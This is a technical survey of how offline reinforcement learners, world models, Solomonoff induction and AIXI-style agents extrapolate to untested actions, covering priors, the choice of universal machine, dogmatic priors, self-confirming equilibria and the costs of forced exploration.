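# Extrapolation beyond observed data in learned world models and offline reinforcement learning

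## Predictors, actions and missing data

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past actions and their results, with no further trials. A learned world model is a program trained on such a record to predict what will follow a given action. Engineers use both where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, as in medicine or driving. Both also produce outputs for actions and situations that are not in the record, and the record cannot be used to check those outputs.

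Suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B, and its log records a hundred presses of A and none of B. Each press of A paid one coin. A learner trained on this log must predict what B does. B might also pay one coin, or it might pay nothing, pay fifty coins or take one. All these hypotheses fit the log perfectly, and a thousand more presses of A would not rule any of them out. The same problem can arise in practice. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that always does the same thing in the same situation sees the results of only one action, so it cannot compare that action with the others.

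A trained predictor returns some output for any input, including inputs its training data doesn't cover. For those inputs, the output depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to one hypothesis over another when both fit its data equally well. The bias may be a deliberate preference for simple rules, or it may be an accident. For example, if the learner is a table with one number per button, and the programmer filled it with zeros before training, then the prediction for B is still zero after training because no data changed it.

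*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses a counting argument to show that a learner without a bias learns nothing about inputs outside its data. With n possible inputs and k possible outputs, there are kⁿ functions, and such a learner gives them all equal probability. Once it has seen the correct output for m of the inputs, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions still fit. These are still equally probable, and they split evenly over the possible outputs for each unseen input. With two buttons and two outcomes (pays, doesn't pay), there are four functions. The log eliminates the two under which A doesn't pay. B pays under only one of the remaining two, so the learner has learned nothing about B.

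Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems, and people disagree about how much they prove. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) draws the modest conclusion that any mechanical procedure for turning data into conclusions must have an inductive bias. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the theorems' premise, that all possible observations are equally likely, is absurd as a description of the real world, which has structure. In a structured world, a learner that prefers the simplest hypothesis consistent with its data (Occam's razor) can provably succeed. Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that weighs all computable hypotheses and favours the short ones, is the purest form of such a learner.

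The reply seems right about induction in general, but it doesn't help much with button B. The treatise quotes Mitchell's assumption that a hypothesis which does well on a large enough set of training examples will also do well on unobserved ones. That can't be true of every hypothesis that fits the button log, because those hypotheses contradict each other about B. The log has a hundred presses of A and none of B, so it is a decent training set only for A. Occam's razor may still pick the correct answer for B, but the log can't be used to check whether it has.

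### Updating on evidence

Using probabilities doesn't remove the problem, but it makes the problem easier to locate. A Bayesian learner assigns each hypothesis a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Suppose the machine pays out at random, the learner considers three hypotheses, and the log now contains three presses of A, all of which paid out.

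| Hypothesis | Chance that A pays | Chance that B pays | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both buttons good | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| B a dud | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| B the better one | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

For "both buttons good" the product is 0.50 × 0.8³ = 0.256. The other two products are 0.128 and 0.016, and dividing each of the three by their total, 0.4, gives the last column. The learner's estimated probability that B will give a reward is the average of the B column, weighted by the probabilities in the last column. It has fallen from 0.65 to 0.58, although no one pressed B. Evidence about one action can therefore change the estimate for another, but only through links that whoever wrote the hypotheses built into them.

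The odds between the top two rows, "both buttons good" and "B a dud", are still two to one because both hypotheses make the same predictions about A, so pressing A can't change them. If A keeps paying 80% of the time, the estimate for B settles near 0.57. A second learner with the two priors swapped would settle near 0.33 on the same log, and no number of further A-presses would bring the two learners to agree. A single press of B that failed to pay would shift the first learner's odds to more than two to one in favour of "B a dud". Doubt of this kind, which comes from missing data and would shrink with more data, is called epistemic uncertainty.

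### States, actions and values

The machine has no memory, so one press does not affect the next. In most tasks, however, an action also changes the situation the agent faces next. Reinforcement learning calls this situation the state, and a robot's state might include its position and speed. The agent takes an action, receives a reward (a number that rates the immediate result), and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state.

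The agent's goal is a high total reward over time, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the estimated total discounted future reward from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards. An agent with correct Q-values for the best possible policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

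Getting those values is the hard part. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods and the basis of many current ones, works through recorded steps. Each consists of a state s, an action a, the reward r that followed and the next state s′. For each step the method moves its estimate Q(s,a) towards this number, the Bellman target:

r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

The target is the reward actually received plus the highest estimated value of any action in the next state, discounted by one step. Updating the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next is called bootstrapping. It lets the learner improve its estimates without waiting for the end of a long task.

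For example, if the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the current estimates in the next state are 5 for action A and 20 for action B, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. If A were the only option, it would be 5.5. The values of r and s′ come from the log, but a′ does not, because the maximum is taken over every action available in s′, including any that nobody has tried there. In their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) count this among the largest practical obstacles to learning from fixed data. During training, the method looks up values only at states from the dataset, but for whatever actions the new policy chooses.

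A world model goes about things differently. Instead of estimating long-run value directly, it predicts the next state (and often the reward) from the current state and an action, and the agent then plans or practises inside the predictions. Gammelli and colleagues give the basic recipe. Run some policy and record what happens, fit a model f to the record, then use f to choose actions. Fitting means making this sum small over the recorded steps:

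Σ ‖f(s,a) − s′‖²

Each term in the sum is the squared distance between the predicted next state and the real one. A state-action pair missing from the record contributes no term, so no prediction about it can increase the sum. A model can therefore have almost no error on its data and still be badly wrong about B. Gammelli and colleagues suggest keeping a range of plausible models, weighted by Bayes' rule, and scoring each plan by its average result across them. This helps when the models predict different results for the plan, but the weights on models that differ only in their predictions about untried actions still come from the prior, as they did with the buttons.

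### Online and offline learning

A dataset's behaviour policy is the policy that produced it. This could be a team of doctors, a human driver, an older program, or a mixture of these. Coverage is the extent to which the dataset includes the states and actions that a given policy would visit, so it depends on the policy. The button log, for example, has full coverage for "always press A" and none for "always press B".

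In online learning, the agent gathers its own data, usually with its latest policy. If the true value of action B is 2 rather than the earlier estimate of 20, an online agent goes to the state where B is available, takes B, gets a low return, and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, note that overestimates can be useful online because they lead the agent to collect data where it has little.

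Underestimates are harder to correct. If the estimate for B is too low, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate never tries B, so it never corrects the error. The usual fix is to have the agent act at random a small fraction of the time. The proof that Q-learning converges to the correct values assumes that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often, which requires some exploration of this kind.

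Offline, the estimate of 20 stays because no new trial corrects it, and the target of 19 goes into training on every pass through the data. When the values are stored in a table, the effect of a missing pair can be described exactly. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the best values for an altered world, in which taking the missing action ends the task and gives a reward equal to the pair's initial value in the table. The learner therefore plans as if the programmer's initial zero were the real reward for that action. Neural networks have no equally simple description. A network's value for a missing pair depends on what it learned from similar pairs, and it can be arbitrarily wrong without enough data nearby.

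A policy can only do better than the behaviour policy by acting differently from it somewhere, so forbidding the learner to consider anything outside the log can limit improvement. Levine and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as answering counterfactual queries, questions about what would have happened under a course of action that the data do not show. Some of these questions are reasonable. In their example, a cooking robot with records of one soup made with onions and meat and another made with carrots and cucumbers could plausibly learn to make a soup with onions and carrots. The bias that lets a learner extrapolate to the third soup also makes it extrapolate to button B, and the output looks the same in both cases. If the data contain no trace of high-reward situations, the learner may have no way to discover them, whatever method it uses. Levine and colleagues set that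 problem aside by assuming that the dataset covers these situations well enough.

### Missing, scarce and confounded data

Three different troubles can make a learner wrong about an action, and they call for different cures.

Data are missing when the log has no examples of an action in some situation, and scarce when it has a few but chance dominates them. For example, if button B gave a reward on all three recorded presses, it might still be a button that gives one only half the time, since such a button would reward all three presses one time in eight. More logging under the same behaviour policy fixes scarcity, but whether it supplies missing data depends on why they are missing. Statisticians who study medical treatments make this distinction when they discuss positivity, the requirement that every kind of patient has some chance of getting every treatment. *A Practical Introduction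 to Bayesian Estimation of Causal Effects* (2020) separates structural violations, such as a protocol that forbids a treatment above a certain age, from random ones, such as a small sample that happens to include no diabetic men on the treatment. A larger sample will probably fix a random violation but will never fix a structural one. The two can look identical in the data. *Positivity* (2022) includes a table of patients whose empty cells are consistent with either explanation, so one has to know how treatments were chosen to tell which applies.

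Confounding is a separate problem that can occur even when data are plentiful. It arises when people chose the recorded actions for reasons that are missing from the log and that also affected the result. Suppose doctors give treatment B mostly to patients who look gravely ill and treatment A mostly to the rest, but don't record how ill each patient looks. Of 100 grave cases, 90 get B, and of 100 mild cases, 10 do. B is better for both groups, curing 50% of grave cases against 30% for A, and 90% of mild cases against 80%. Overall, though, the log has 54 cures among the 100 patients on B and 75 among the 100 on A. A learner would therefore estimate that A is much better, and ten times as many records would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

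*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the earlier decision-maker had information that the learner lacks, so the logged association between action and reward is no longer the effect of the action. Much of the theory of offline learning assumes that the decision-maker had no such information. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025), nobody can verify this assumption from offline data, and it often fails in practice.

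Missing data is the subject from here on. Scarcity and confounding come in where a real dataset has them too, which is often.

Missing data causes two main practical problems. Extrapolation error, a term from Fujimoto and colleagues, is error in value estimates for state-action pairs that are missing or rare in the data. The Bellman target carries this error into the estimates for pairs that the data do contain, and overestimates spread most easily because the maximum selects the highest estimate. Model exploitation occurs when a policy does well in a world model because of the model's errors but does worse in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores strictly higher than another in the model but strictly lower in the real environment.

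## What is proved about the ideal predictor on and off its observed sequence

Solomonoff induction has none of the practical limits of a real learner, such as finite computing power. If even this method cannot make reliable predictions about button B, then small networks and short training runs are not the underlying cause of the problem. Mathematicians have proved strong results about the method's accuracy, but only for the histories that actually occur.

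### The universal mixture

The predictor takes a sequence of zeros and ones and gives probabilities for the next symbol. A source μ generates the sequence, and μ(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with the string x. The source may be random, like a biased coin, or it may always produce the same sequence, such as the binary digits of π. The predictor isn't given μ, and the only assumption about μ is that some program can compute it.

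Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, gives two definitions of Solomonoff's predictor that agree up to a constant factor. One uses a universal machine, which is a computer that can run every program, and feeds it fair coin flips in place of a program. The flips spell out any particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^−ℓ, so short programs come up far more often than long ones. M(x) is then the probability that the machine's output begins with x. The other definition is a weighted sum, the universal mixture:

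M(x) = Σ 2^−K(ν) ν(x)

The sum runs over all computable sources ν, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. (Strictly, the sum also includes some defective sources whose probabilities add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output.) A source whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million, and each additional bit halves the weight. The predicted probability that symbol y follows the history x is M(xy)/M(x). This is Bayes' rule with 2^−K(ν) as the prior, so it works like the table of three hypotheses about the buttons, but with infinitely many rows.

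### Solomonoff's bound

No term in the sum is negative, so M is at least as large as any single term. For the true source this gives

M(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) μ(x)

for every string x. This property is called dominance, and nearly everything else follows from it.

The reason is easiest to see when the source always produces the same sequence. Suppose the source's program has 20 bits, and a gambler always bets on the symbol that M makes more likely. Whenever the gambler loses, M gave the true symbol a probability of at most one half, so M(x) falls by at least half. But dominance keeps M(x) from falling below 2^−20, so the gambler loses at most 20 bets, however long the sequence runs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses this halving argument for any predictor that dominates the source.

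For random sources, the corresponding result is Solomonoff's bound. At each step, take the difference between M's probability for a symbol and the true probability, square it, and add up the squares over both symbols and all steps. The expected total is at most

K(μ) ln 2

(Hutter's version has half this number, plus a constant, because it counts only the error on the symbol 0.) For a 20-bit source, the total is at most 13.9 over an infinite sequence, so the expected number of predictions that are off by more than 0.1 is at most about 700. The theorem doesn't fix when those errors happen, as Hutter points out, so some may come after a million good predictions. Leike adds that even on a computable sequence, M's probability for the correct symbol approaches one more slowly than any computable function.

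The proof starts from dominance, which limits the ratio μ(x)/M(x) to at most 2^K(μ), so the logarithm of the ratio is at most K(μ) ln 2. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the one-step predictions, so this logarithm is a sum with one term per step. Averaging over sequences drawn from μ turns each term into a relative entropy, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Each relative entropy is at least as large as the expected squared error at that step, so the expected squared errors add up to at most K(μ) ln 2.

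The averaging in the last step limits what the theorem covers. Written out, the bounded quantity is

Σ μ(h) × (squared error after h)

where the sum runs over all possible histories h. If μ never produces a history, its term is zero however bad the prediction after it would be. The sum that engineers minimise when they fit a world model has the same gap. Even histories that do have some chance of occurring get little protection one at a time. If a history has probability one in a billion, M can be completely wrong after it at a cost of at most two billionths out of a budget of 13.9.

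A guarantee also holds without the assumption that μ generated the data. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) scores predictors by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. On every finite sequence, a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most a constant. With the weights above, the constant is the length of that predictor's program in bits. This guarantee is stronger in one way, because it requires no true source, but it too covers only losses on outcomes that occurred.

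### Another next symbol and another past

"Off-sequence" can refer to a next symbol other than the one that came after the true past, or to a prediction made after a past that never happened. A button B that nobody has pressed involves both cases, but the mathematics of the two is very different.

Hutter proves that, after the true past, the difference between M's probability and the true probability tends to zero with probability one for any next symbol, including those that do not actually come next. Leike gives a stronger result that covers the entire future. As the true history grows, the largest gap between M's probability and the true probability, over every event that might still happen, tends to zero. This is called strong merging.

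The ratio of the mixture's probability to the true probability tends to one for the symbols that occur, but it can grow without limit for a symbol that doesn't. Hutter's counterexample mixes two sources. Under the true source, called "cubic", the chance of a 1 at step t is ½t^−3. Under the other, called "square", it is ½t^−2. Both make 1s so rare that an endless run of zeros has a 45% chance under the cubic source and a 36% chance under the square one. A run of zeros therefore never rules out the square source, which keeps a fixed share of the weight and supplies nearly all of the mixture's probability for a 1.

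With equal prior weights, the true chance of a 1 after 999 zeros is 5 in ten billion, and the mixture's estimate is about 440 times as high. The difference is only about two in ten million, so the theorem about differences holds. But a decision may depend on the ratio. If a 1 would cost ten million coins, the true expected loss is 0.005 coins, while the mixture's estimate is more than two coins.

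Li and Vitányi overlooked this distinction in their standard textbook, where a theorem stated that the ratio tends to one without requiring the continuation to be the one that occurs. Hutter (2003) corrects the theorem in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*.

A bad ratio also leads to a bad prediction one step later. Suppose that, after the first 1, the cubic source would produce only 1s and the square source only 0s. After 999 zeros and a 1, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 800 to 1 for the square source, because the 1 was much more probable under that source. The mixture would therefore predict a 0 with near certainty, although the true source, the cubic one, would produce a 1. This doesn't violate Solomonoff's bound, because that history has a probability of about two in ten billion under the true source.

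No convergence theorem applies after a past x with probability zero under μ, where the true conditional probability, μ(xy)/μ(x), becomes zero divided by zero. M still returns a number, since every finite string is the output of some program. If all one has is a probability distribution over sequences, one might say that this number is neither right nor wrong. But a prediction about an action can be right or wrong, because button B is a real button and something would happen if someone pressed it.

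### Eight to one after a million presses

Leike handles actions by supplying them to each program on a separate input tape, and the program outputs the results. Two programs can then make the same predictions for every history in a log but different ones for an action outside it.

Suppose that button A on the two-button machine pays 80% of the time, and that we consider only two programs. Under Same, a 20-bit program, both buttons pay at that rate. Under Dud, a 23-bit program, A pays at that rate but B never pays, and describing this exception takes the three extra bits. The prior odds are 2^−20 to 2^−23, or 8 to 1 in favour of Same.

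Now someone presses A a million times. Each result has the same probability under Same as under Dud, so the odds between them are still 8 to 1.

The million presses are strong evidence about A. If Dud had put A's rate at 79% rather than 80%, and 80% were correct, a typical log of this length would favour Same by a factor of more than 10^100. But the log provides no evidence about which of them is right about B, where they disagree completely.

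Solomonoff's bound still holds here. The mixture's predictions about A are exactly right from the first press, so its total error on the sequence is zero. Its estimate for B stays at 71% because 8/9 of the weight is on Same. If Dud is true, that estimate is badly wrong and will remain so as long as nobody presses B.

### The choice of machine

The 8 to 1 ratio is not objective, because it depends on the choice of universal machine. The ratio comes from the lengths of the programs, which depend on the programming language, and the universal machine fixes that language. There are infinitely many universal machines.

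We can reverse the odds by building a new machine from the old one. The new machine starts by reading one bit. If the bit is 1, it runs Dud. If the bit is 0, it passes the rest of the input to the old machine. The new machine is still universal, because every old program runs on it with a 0 in front. But Dud is now 1 bit long and Same is 21, so the prior odds are 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one, in favour of Dud. The million presses of A don't change these odds either.

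The invariance theorem is the usual answer to worries about the choice of machine. For any two universal machines, there is a constant c such that their shortest programs for any given output differ in length by at most c bits. In this example the largest change is 22 bits, for Dud.

On the observed sequence, such a constant has little lasting effect because accumulating data eventually outweigh it. It raises Solomonoff's bound by at most c ln 2, or about 15 for 22 bits, so the bound stays finite. Leike notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the limit even for terrible choices of machine, although the constant can be so large that it rules out any machine-independent guarantee for a finite time.

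There is no such limit for button B, because the amount of data about B stays at zero and never outweighs the constant. A change of one bit for Same and 22 for Dud was enough to turn odds of 8 to 1 into a million to one the other way. The theorem guarantees that the change is finite, but the original odds depended on a difference of only three bits, so a finite change can easily reverse them.

Sterkenburg makes a related point about the order in which the machines and the sequence are chosen. For two machines fixed in advance, the complexities per symbol converge as the sequence grows. But if the sequence is fixed first, one can then pick two machines whose complexities for it differ by any amount. The second case applies to someone with a finished log and a question about B.

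### From predictions to the value of actions

Besides knowing what comes next, an agent needs to know the value of a policy, which is the expected discounted reward from following it. Leike scales this value to lie between 0 and 1 and proves a theorem, called on-policy value convergence, about how well a learner can estimate it.

Suppose an agent follows a policy π in the true environment μ and predicts with a Bayesian mixture that gives μ a positive weight. As the history grows, the difference between the mixture's estimate of π's value and the true value tends to zero with probability one. The proof uses strong merging, in which dominance makes the mixture's probabilities for the whole future converge to the true ones. A value is an average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the estimated and true values can't differ by more than the largest gap between the two sets of probabilities, which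 tends to zero.

The result doesn't depend much on the details of the predictor. Leike proves the same convergence for a learner that replaces the mixture with the single hypothesis that best trades off length and fit. He also proves a weaker version, for the average error over time, using the speed prior, which penalises slow programs. That version requires a bounded effective horizon and an environment that a program can estimate in polynomial time.

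In every version of the theorem, the policy π that produces the history is also the policy whose value the learner estimates. For a fixed dataset, π is the behaviour policy. Leaving confounding aside, as the log from one hospital grows, the ideal predictor would learn how well patients do under that hospital's own way of treating them. The theorem does not guarantee the same for a new way of treating them, which is usually the reason for studying the log.

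Leike himself points out that the agent learns the value of its own actions but not of actions it never takes, so it may underrate a better policy indefinitely.

A variant of the button example shows how large the mistake can be. Button A still pays 80% of the time, but now B never pays under the 20-bit program and always pays under the true, 23-bit program. An agent that always presses A correctly estimates the value of doing so at 0.8, but it estimates the value of always pressing B at 1/9, or about 0.11, when the true value is 1. Both estimates come from the same formula and posterior, but even after a million presses of A, a theorem supports only the 0.8 estimate.

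### Whether simplicity needs a justification

The theorems hold for any positive weights, so they can't justify preferring the weights 2^−K(ν). Philosophers disagree about whether anything else justifies giving more trust to short programs' predictions about button B.

Sterkenburg thinks that simplicity adds nothing to the case for Solomonoff's predictor. The predictor is reliable because of dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis have positive weight. He also cites a representation theorem showing that the same class of predictors can be defined without fair coin flips, and so without the neat link between probability and program length. Any predictor favours whatever is short in some description language, just as any prior favours whatever it makes probable. Calling a hypothesis simple therefore means little more than that it has a short description in the chosen language.

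This criticism matters little on the observed sequence, where the predictor works whether or not simplicity is the reason. It matters much more off the sequence, where the answer depends on the weights. The proofs hold equally for weights that give the opposite answer, so no proof of this kind can support the answer about B.

No computable predictor has Solomonoff induction's guarantee. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, following an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence, yet the predictor never learns it. Since every real system has to be computable, this result is a problem for the common defence of Solomonoff induction as an ideal that real systems can approach as computers improve.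 Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to the ideal for some choice of universal machine, so the advice to approximate it does not exclude any computable method.

According to Sterkenburg, Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023) argues that supporters of Solomonoff prediction can't consistently answer two objections. They answer the objection that the predictor is incomputable by saying that one can use computable approximations. They answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that all the predictors converge in the limit. But two approximations need not converge to each other, so supporters can't give both answers. For untested actions, the second answer fails even for the incomputable ideal predictors, because two that use different machines can disagree about B forever.

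There are better arguments for simplicity than the gold standard, and one is that some preference for it is unavoidable. The weights of infinitely many hypotheses must add up to at most one, so no more than a thousand of them can have a weight above one in a thousand. In any language, all programs beyond a certain length must therefore have very little weight. This is correct, but it applies only as programs get long, and it doesn't determine whether a particular 20-bit program gets more weight than a particular 23-bit one.

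The most persuasive defence, judging by how people use simplicity, is that exceptions take extra bits to specify. Suppose the log also covers a thousand other machines, and B paid at the same rate as A on all of them. A program in which B behaves differently on this machine alone has to specify which machine is the exception. That takes about ten bits in any language that wasn't designed with this machine in mind, so the odds are roughly a thousand to one against the exception. A language can still be designed to give an odd hypothesis a very short program, as when Dud had a length of 1 bit, but only for a few hypotheses at a time, since there are only two 1-bit programs and four 2-bit ones. Someone who chooses the language before hearing the question is therefore unlikely to choose one that favours a particular odd answer.

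This seems a good reason to trust the simple answer when the untested case is one of many and people have tested the others. Strictly, though, the log then does contain relevant evidence, because the other machines show how such buttons behave. The defence is much weaker when the untested actions have something in common, such as being the ones that a careful doctor or driver always avoids. "Every action that this policy avoids ends in disaster" is a single rule, which can be short if the policy is simple. It fits every log that the policy could produce, but so does the rule that all those actions are harmless. Leike's dogmatic prior, which can keep an ideal agent following one fixed policy, relies on the first kind of rule.

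## What is proved about ideal agents that act on untested beliefs

A wrong prediction about button B matters only when the learner itself chooses which button to press, because a low estimate then keeps the learner from trying B.

The standard ideal agent is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI predicts the results of its actions with a universal mixture over computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected discounted reward under that mixture. On-policy value convergence applies only to AIXI's value estimate for the policy it follows, but AIXI chooses that policy by comparing this estimate with its estimates for all other policies.

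### A prior that enforces any policy

Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how badly this comparison can fail. For any computable policy π, such as "always press A", and any universal mixture ξ, they define a new environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. After the first deviation from π, the reward is always 0.

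The next step is to mix the two, with ε a small positive number:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

ξ′ still assigns every computable environment a positive weight, so it is also a universal mixture, and the theorems about observed sequences hold for it. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ the dogmatic prior.

The prior odds of ν against ξ are 1 to ε. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything that happens, so updating by Bayes' rule does not change the odds. The weights, rescaled to sum to one, are 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ, however long the history. With ε = 0.01, they are about 0.9901 and 0.0099.

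The agent's estimate for following π is the same as ξ's, since ν and ξ agree there. Its estimate for any deviation is at most 0.0099, because a deviation gets a reward of 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ. So the agent keeps following π whenever ξ's estimate for π is above 0.01. Suppose each press of A gives a reward of 0.02 and each press of B would give 1. The agent learns that A gives 0.02, but its estimate for pressing B stays below 0.01, so it keeps pressing A forever.

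Leike and Hutter show that the agent's value can be made arbitrarily close to that of π in every environment by making ε small enough. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal mixture. Calling an agent Bayes-optimal without specifying its prior therefore rules out no behaviour. For a predictor, changing the universal machine adds a bounded amount of error, but Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no comparable invariance theorem.

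One can fairly object that nobody would choose the indifference prior, another of Leike and Hutter's examples. It uses a new machine that reads the first m bits of each program as a key and flips the agent's kth action if the kth bit is 1. Averaged over all keys, every sequence of m actions leads to the same predictions, so an agent with a lifetime of m steps has no reason to prefer any action. But every program for this machine is longer than m bits, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the choice unnatural. The dogmatic prior is less contrived, but its punishment clause is still an exception that takes extra bits to write in a language not designed for it.

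### When a good enough action ends the search

A Bayesian agent can get stuck even when its prior is not contrived. Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environments, and Leike restates the proof with two actions. Action β always gives a reward of ½. Action α starts a detour that gives no reward, and the detours get longer over time. A detour that starts at step t is long enough that at most 1/t of the agent's discounted future comes after it.

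The agent takes the detour only finitely often. To see why, suppose it took the detour infinitely often. At the start of each late detour, the true value of its policy would be close to zero, so by on-policy value convergence its own estimate would be too. But the true environment is deterministic, so the posterior weight of that environment never falls below its prior weight w. The agent could earn ½ there by staying with β, so its estimate for the best policy is always at least w/2, which contradicts an estimate close to zero.

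In an otherwise identical environment, α gives a reward of 1 from some time after the last detour. The agent's history is the same in both environments, so it takes the same actions. It receives ½ per step forever when it could have had 1. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, and it occurs under every prior that gives all computable environments some weight.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a numerical example that fits the two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of ½. Button B gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The prior assigns probability ½ to B never giving a reward, and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to B's rewards starting at step i, for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

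At step 0, B has a one in four chance of already paying. Trying it once, and going back to A if it fails, is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. Always pressing A is worth 0.5, so the agent should try B. But suppose it presses B at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every starting step up to 100 and raises the probability that B never pays to 102/103. Another press of B is then worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, so the agent never presses B again and won't find out if B starts to pay at step 150.

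The agent's choice is reasonable under its own prior, and the problem is its data rather than its inference. Leike discusses a theorem of Hutter's which implies that a Bayesian agent does become optimal on a history generated by a different policy, if that policy explores enough.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

The same problem arises in game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others would actually do. Fudenberg and Levine's self-confirming equilibrium, from 1993, is a weaker condition. Each strategy must be a best reply to the player's beliefs, but those beliefs need to be correct only about situations that arise in play.

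For example, suppose a firm stays out of a market because it expects the established seller to start a price war, when in fact the seller would share the market. Staying out is the firm's best decision given its belief, and because it never enters, it never sees how the seller would respond. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, since the firm would gain by entering, but nothing that either company observes will change it.

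Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium, from the same year, is closely related. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build on it for Bayesian agents that predict their own actions as well as those of other agents. They prove that if each agent's prior gives some weight to the truth, the agents converge to approximate best replies to their own subjective beliefs. They also define a separate equilibrium for agents that take the true similarities between them into account, but the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that agents reach it.

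### Forced exploration and its price

The obvious way to fix an agent that acts on untested beliefs is to make it try actions that look bad. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, its value approaches the best value still attainable. Trying random actions at a declining rate doesn't guarantee this when the class includes every computable environment, because in some environments the important features appear too rarely for the agent to find them this way.

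Thompson sampling does better. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a full effective horizon, and then draws again. The true environment keeps a positive posterior weight, so the agent continues to draw it. An environment that predicts too much reward loses weight when the agent draws it and receives less, and one that predicts too little loses weight when the agent follows the policy for another draw and receives more than it predicted. Leike proves that the expected gap between the optimal value and the agent's value tends to zero.

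This also overcomes the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred comes from the part of the mixture without the punishment. Eventually such a draw leads the agent to take a forbidden action, and the first reward after that rules out ν.

Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward even where nothing is dangerous. Leike describes a machine with 101 buttons. One is known to pay 1 − ε coins, one of the other hundred pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With ε = 0.01, the Bayes-optimal agent presses the known button and, over a hundred presses, loses 1 coin in total compared with always pressing the best button. Thompson sampling tries the other buttons until it finds the best one, and loses about 50. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) reports that Thompson sampling was also slow in a simulated 10 × 10 maze with one source of reward. In 50 runs, it never found the source before step 50,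 and it started far more slowly than the Bayesian agent. It still did better than Q-learning with random exploration.

The harm can be much greater if some mistakes are permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the gap closes with probability one, then every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, also with probability one. For the event "the agent is destroyed", this means that the agent either is destroyed or reaches a point after which it has no recognisable opportunity to bring about its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since an autopilot that has no way to crash the aircraft probably has little control over it.

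The proof first shows that such an agent tries everything. Suppose it tries some course of action only finitely often, although the opportunity keeps coming up. There is another possible environment that matches the real one so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. An asymptotically optimal agent must approach optimal value in that environment too, but this agent never makes the extra try and so fails to, which is a contradiction. This step needs a "no heaven" assumption, that the real environment doesn't already offer near-maximal reward forever.

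The second step follows because the agent tries dangerous actions infinitely many times. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand tries is at most about 4 in 100,000, and its chance of surviving all of them is zero.

This doesn't contradict asymptotic optimality, because the definition compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. Once every action gives zero reward, every action is optimal. Leike's example of an unlearnable problem has the same structure. One of two actions leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which.

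The theorem gives no time limit for the agent's destruction, which could be very far off. It also assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. If an engineer builds in the knowledge that driving off a cliff brings no eternal reward, the agent has no reason to test it. It is less clear whether the theorem covers Thompson sampling. Cohen, Catt and Hutter have a second version for agents whose average gap closes over time, and they count Thompson sampling among these, but Leike leaves open whether it belongs there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter also state that Thompson sampling satisfies the "try everything" property even without the assumption about heaven.

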